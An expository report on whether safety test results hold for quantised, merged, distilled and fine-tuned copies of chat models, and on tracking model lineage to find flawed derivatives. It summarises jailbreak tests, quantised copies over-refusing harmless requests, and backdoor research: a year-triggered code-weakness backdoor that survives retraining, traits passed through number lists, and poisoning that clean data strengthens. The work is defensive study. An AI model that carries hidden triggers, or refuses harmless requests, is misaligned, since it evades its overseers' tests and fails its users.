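Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that a chat model running on a phone or laptop is usually a 4-bit copy, while the safety tests cover the original. Kaya compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. One test used 400 jailbreak prompts, requests written to get round a model's safeguards. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer of these than the original did. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In another test, designed to make refusing harder, the copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful text more often than the original. Qwen3-4B didn't change significantly in either test.

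Two studies also found changes in both directions. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) covers refusals of harmful medical requests, and *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) covers refusals of 250 safe requests that sound dangerous. The table combines their results with those of the first study.

| Model | What the test measured | Original | 4-bit copy |
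|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Complied with jailbreak prompts | 45.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Produced harmful text in the harder test | 18.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refused harmful medical requests | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Meditron-7B | Refused harmful medical requests | 10.2% | 7.3% |
| Several small models, pooled | Refused safe requests | 18.6% | 19.1% |

Individual models changed in ways that the pooled figure doesn't show. Refusals of safe requests rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The 6.2-point increase for Qwen2.5-3B may be too low, because it comes from an AI judge that missed many harmful replies. The increase was 19.4 points according to Kaya's own labels, though with a wide margin of error.

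General quality is a poor predictor of these changes. Of the five models in the medical study, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical questions best but lost more than a sixth of its refusals. Kaya also replaced the rounding errors with random changes of the same overall size. These moved refusals by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero, whereas half of the real error produced more than half of the change in Llama. The effect therefore depends on exactly how the software rounded each weight, so two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently.

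The common GGUF format Q4_K_M did not noticeably change either Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya also cites an earlier audit in which some other formats changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, but no Q4_K_M copy changed them by more than 3. However, redistributors sometimes use the Q4_K_M label for files that depart from the standard recipe, as bartowski did, so the label alone doesn't guarantee the same result.

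A single changed answer is weak evidence that a modified model is less safe. Kaya's 8-bit copies had almost the same overall rates as the originals, but the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts. If a user finds one request that the original refuses and the copy answers, the difference is probably this kind of noise.

### Merging and distillation

The few results on merging are also mixed. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging the chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with their base versions, which lack chat training. As the base version's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base model's level, between roughly 43% and 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

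A merged model can score outside the range of its parents, so the researchers can't conclude that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. The base model is also the wrong comparison for most users. Someone who downloads a merge with a chat model's name probably expects the chat model's safeguards, and won't be much reassured that the base model was no safer.

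Merges of two chat models may keep more of their safeguards. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), merged versions of Llama 2 still refused every plain harmful request in the test, but they inherited weaknesses from their shared parent. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that merging can even restore safeguards damaged by fine-tuning, but it still recommends testing merged models separately. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) notes that earlier studies of safety in merged models relied on fixed lists of prompts. A fixed list can't show how a model would respond to someone who adapts each prompt to the model's last answer.

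Distillation is harder to assess because there are two possible "before" scores, the teacher's and the student's own, and neither carries over to the distilled model. Anthropic's safety test results for Claude don't apply to a Qwen model trained on Claude's answers, and that training may have changed how the Qwen model performs on Alibaba's tests.

A student model can also pick up traits that aren't visible in its training text. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student on the lists, which contained no German. With 100,000 lists, one student based on Gemma-3-4B answered ordinary questions in German 74% of the time when the prompt contained a name from its training prompts. They also passed on misaligned behaviour through numbers. Earlier work found that this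 kind of transfer requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, so it is more likely between two models in the same family than between Claude and Qwen.

### Hidden behaviour

These studies all test a model on a known list of prompts. A backdoor can go undetected in such tests because it stays inactive until a particular trigger appears.

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive further training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models, so the result may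 not hold for every small model on a hub.

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. They trained a Qwen3-8B student on 5,000 lists of numbers from the German-speaking teacher, all from prompts with the name Michael. The student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists from prompts with other names or none and trained a new student. It answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and 0% otherwise.

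They explain this with a simple regression model, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose the student learns one weight, u, for the task of continuing numbers and another, v, for the name. Suppose also that the task is three times as prominent as the name. To fit the poisoned examples, the student needs

3u + v = 1.

Training tends to favour small weights. The solution with the smallest u² + v² is u = 0.3 and v = 0.1, so the trait becomes attached mostly to the task. An ordinary question that mentions Michael doesn't involve the task, so it scores only 0.1. The clean examples show the task without the trait, which adds a second requirement, 3u = 0. Now u = 0 and v = 1, so the name alone is enough to produce German.

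The effect also appeared outside number lists. Trained on 600 poisoned examples made from obsolete bird names, Qwen3-8B imitated a nineteenth-century speaker in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%. In an experiment on misaligned answers, mixing in clean data raised the rate from 6.7% to 15.7% under the triggering instructions and left it about the same under ordinary ones.

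The experiments used small models and mixed the poisoned and clean data in one training run, so they don't show that a backdoor in a released model would get stronger when someone else later fine-tunes it on clean data. The results apply more directly to people who combine public datasets, because a dataset that looks harmless when a fine-tuner tries it alone may still create a backdoor when mixed with similar clean data.

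Other results show unwanted traits fading. Clarke and colleagues found that unrelated instruction data weakened the effect, and that it disappeared when there were too few poisoned examples. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that had learned to produce harmful answers. Further training on harmless data reduced its misalignment score on one prompt from 95 to 55. But an open trait like this one is easier to train away than a hidden one, because ordinary prompts bring it out.

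### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Removing dangerous material from the training data might give more durable protection than training a model to refuse. Later training can weaken refusals, but a model that never learned the material has to learn it first. Moonshot AI tried a version of this filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It published the model's weights in early November.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at attacking software as training went on. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the open-weight version but kept ordinary programming tasks. On Moonshot's own test, which gives the model a program's source code and requires a working attack, a version trained with both solved 90.5% of tasks within three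 attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version.

The removal therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the model could still do most of them. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the released version still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the difference survives fine-tuning or merging, so any conclusion about that is inference.

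Casper and colleagues review studies in which leaving whole fields of science, such as biology relevant to weapons, out of the training data produced safeguards that were hard to undo. But this filtering did not work in one study of OpenAI's gpt-oss, and they list whether it would work for hacking as an open question because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

The evidence against durability is stronger here. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so whatever K3 had learned about security was in the weights before that training began. K3.1 Pro also became better at attacks than K3 even without the security material, which suggests that general programming practice improves this ability. A redistributor who fine-tuned K3.1 Pro on ordinary code might raise its score unintentionally. The result of a merge would depend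 on the other model. Quantisation adds no knowledge, so a 4-bit copy would probably score about the same or slightly lower.

K3.1 Pro is a derivative with a familiar name. NIST, the US standards agency, has published test results for K3, the model it derives from. NIST found K3 more capable at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, which was the leading open-weight model in that area in June 2026. Those results don't apply to K3.1 Pro, even though the same company made both models. Neither NIST's results nor Moonshot's 81.0% would apply to a third party's fine-tune of K3.1 Pro.

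### One tested model in four versions

Kaya and Wang and colleagues both tested Llama-3.2-3B, which makes it a convenient model to follow. What comes next is reasoning from the evidence, since no study seems to have put one model through all four changes. Suppose a safety report on the original makes three claims:

- It complies with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which is Kaya's result.
- It can't do a certain dangerous task, such as writing a working attack on a web browser.
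- Its developer kept certain material out of the training data.

| Version | Claims that still hold | What needs retesting | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | All three, in the tested setting | Refusals, if the prompt, software or filters differ | Deployer |
| 4-bit copy | Training data; very probably the dangerous task | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | Redistributor, for each file |
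| Fine-tune | Training data, but only for the parent's training | Refusals and the dangerous task | Whoever fine-tuned it |
| Merge | Training data, if true of both parents | Refusals and the dangerous task | Whoever merged it |

Matching hashes for every file, including the chat template, show that the exact copy is unchanged. A signed test result from protected hardware would also apply to it, but not to the other three versions.

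The report can be wrong about the 4-bit copy in either direction. The default 4-bit file from the software Kaya used complied with 34.8% of the prompts, so the original 45.0% would overstate the danger and hide the extra refusals of harmless requests. The Q4_K_M file showed no clear change. Rounding rarely makes a model more capable, so the claim about the dangerous task probably still holds. The exception is a model whose developer deliberately prepared the weights to misbehave once quantised.

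Testing a small quantised model's refusals takes little compute. Generating 400 answers of at most 128 tokens each from both the original and the copy takes about 100,000 tokens, or about 35 minutes on one computer at 50 tokens a second, plus the time to judge the answers. One test would serve everyone who downloads the same file, so it makes sense for the redistributor to run it and put the result and the file's hash on the model card.

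The effects of fine-tuning are less predictable. Llama-3.2-3B kept its refusals when Wang and colleagues trained it on ordinary instructions, but that is weak evidence about a version trained on medical conversations or a company's emails. New data can also teach the model to do a dangerous task. The person who fine-tuned the model is best placed to test it because they know what the data contained and can look for problems it might cause.

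A merged model takes the most work to check. Its maker should test it against both parents and look up known flaws in each, since a weakness in either could carry over. If a parent's lineage field is empty, the maker can't use it to look up flaws in the models that parent was built from.

Many uploaders won't run these tests, and the law seldom requires them to. The deployer then has to run them or choose another model. A deployer who doesn't know what the model came from has no original to compare it with, and may not know that the report in the model card describes different weights.

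### When someone finds a flaw in the parent

Suppose a researcher discovers that a popular model contains a backdoor. The response has to go through several steps:

1. Identify the affected files by their hashes, and find out which version introduced the backdoor.
2. List the models that other people made from those files.
3. Test each of these with the trigger, since fine-tuning or quantisation may have weakened the backdoor or removed it.
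4. Warn the uploaders and users of the affected models, and replace the files.

Once somebody knows the trigger, testing a model for it may take only a few prompts. Finding all the models that need testing is harder. A hash search finds exact copies, and the model tree shows derivatives whose uploaders declared the parent. Neither finds altered derivatives whose uploaders didn't declare it, so the users of those models can't be warned.

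The gaps grow with each generation. If 60% of uploaders fill in the lineage field, the model tree will link the parent to 60% of its direct derivatives, but to only 36% of the next generation and 22% of the one after that, because a blank entry cuts off everything below it. The true rate for derivatives is unknown, but fewer than a third of all models on Hugging Face had an entry in August 2025.

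Research on inherited flaws has a similar gap. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), for example, used the hub's model tree to choose fine-tuned models to test, and acknowledges that this favours publicly documented models. Undocumented derivatives may well be less safe on average, but such a study is much less likely to include them.

Weight comparison could fill in much of the list, since it works well on the most common kinds of derivative. For an outsider, the main burden would be downloading millions of models, but the hub already has the files. If the hub computed a weight fingerprint for every upload, it could search for a model's undeclared derivatives whenever someone reported a flaw in that model. A loose matching threshold would suit this search, as it does other security work.

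A warning on a hub's repository page may not reach people who have already downloaded the model, since they may never visit that page again. A company that keeps a list of its own models with their hashes and known ancestors could at least check a public warning against that list.

### Whether testing makes lineage unnecessary

There is a good argument for ignoring a model's ancestry and testing the system as it will run. Such a test covers the actual weights, software, prompt and filters. It doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, and it works on models with no documentation. The experiments on fine-tuning and quantisation also support this approach, because they show that some derivatives of a safe model may be unsafe and that a buyer can't identify them just by knowing the parent.

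This argument is right for common behaviour. A company that wants to know how often its assistant refuses harmful requests should measure that directly, since even a perfect record of the model's lineage would not replace the measurement.

Testing with typical prompts is unreliable for finding rare or triggered behaviour. Suppose a backdoor responds to a trigger that appears in one prompt in 100,000. A test with 10,000 typical prompts has only about a 10% chance of including it. An attacker can also choose a trigger that would never occur by accident. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, someone who asked questions without the trigger name would have seen no German, however many they asked.

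Knowing the parent also makes ordinary tests more sensitive, since the tester can give both models the same prompts. When Kaya did this with Llama-3.2-3B, the 4-bit copy refused 54 prompts that the original had answered and answered 13 that the original had refused. With different prompts for each model, Kaya would have needed about three times as many for the same precision. The audit in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) also starts with the parent, the fine-tuned model and the training data, so the auditor can look for what changed, which isn't possible with only the fine-tuned model.

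Knowing a model's lineage won't reveal a backdoor that nobody has discovered, and a flaw in the parent may not have survived in the derivative. A direct test is probably enough for a low-risk use, such as sorting a user's own notes. If one hidden failure could do serious harm, the deployer also needs to know the lineage. Otherwise, when someone discovers a problem in a model, the deployer may not realize that it has been running that model under another name.
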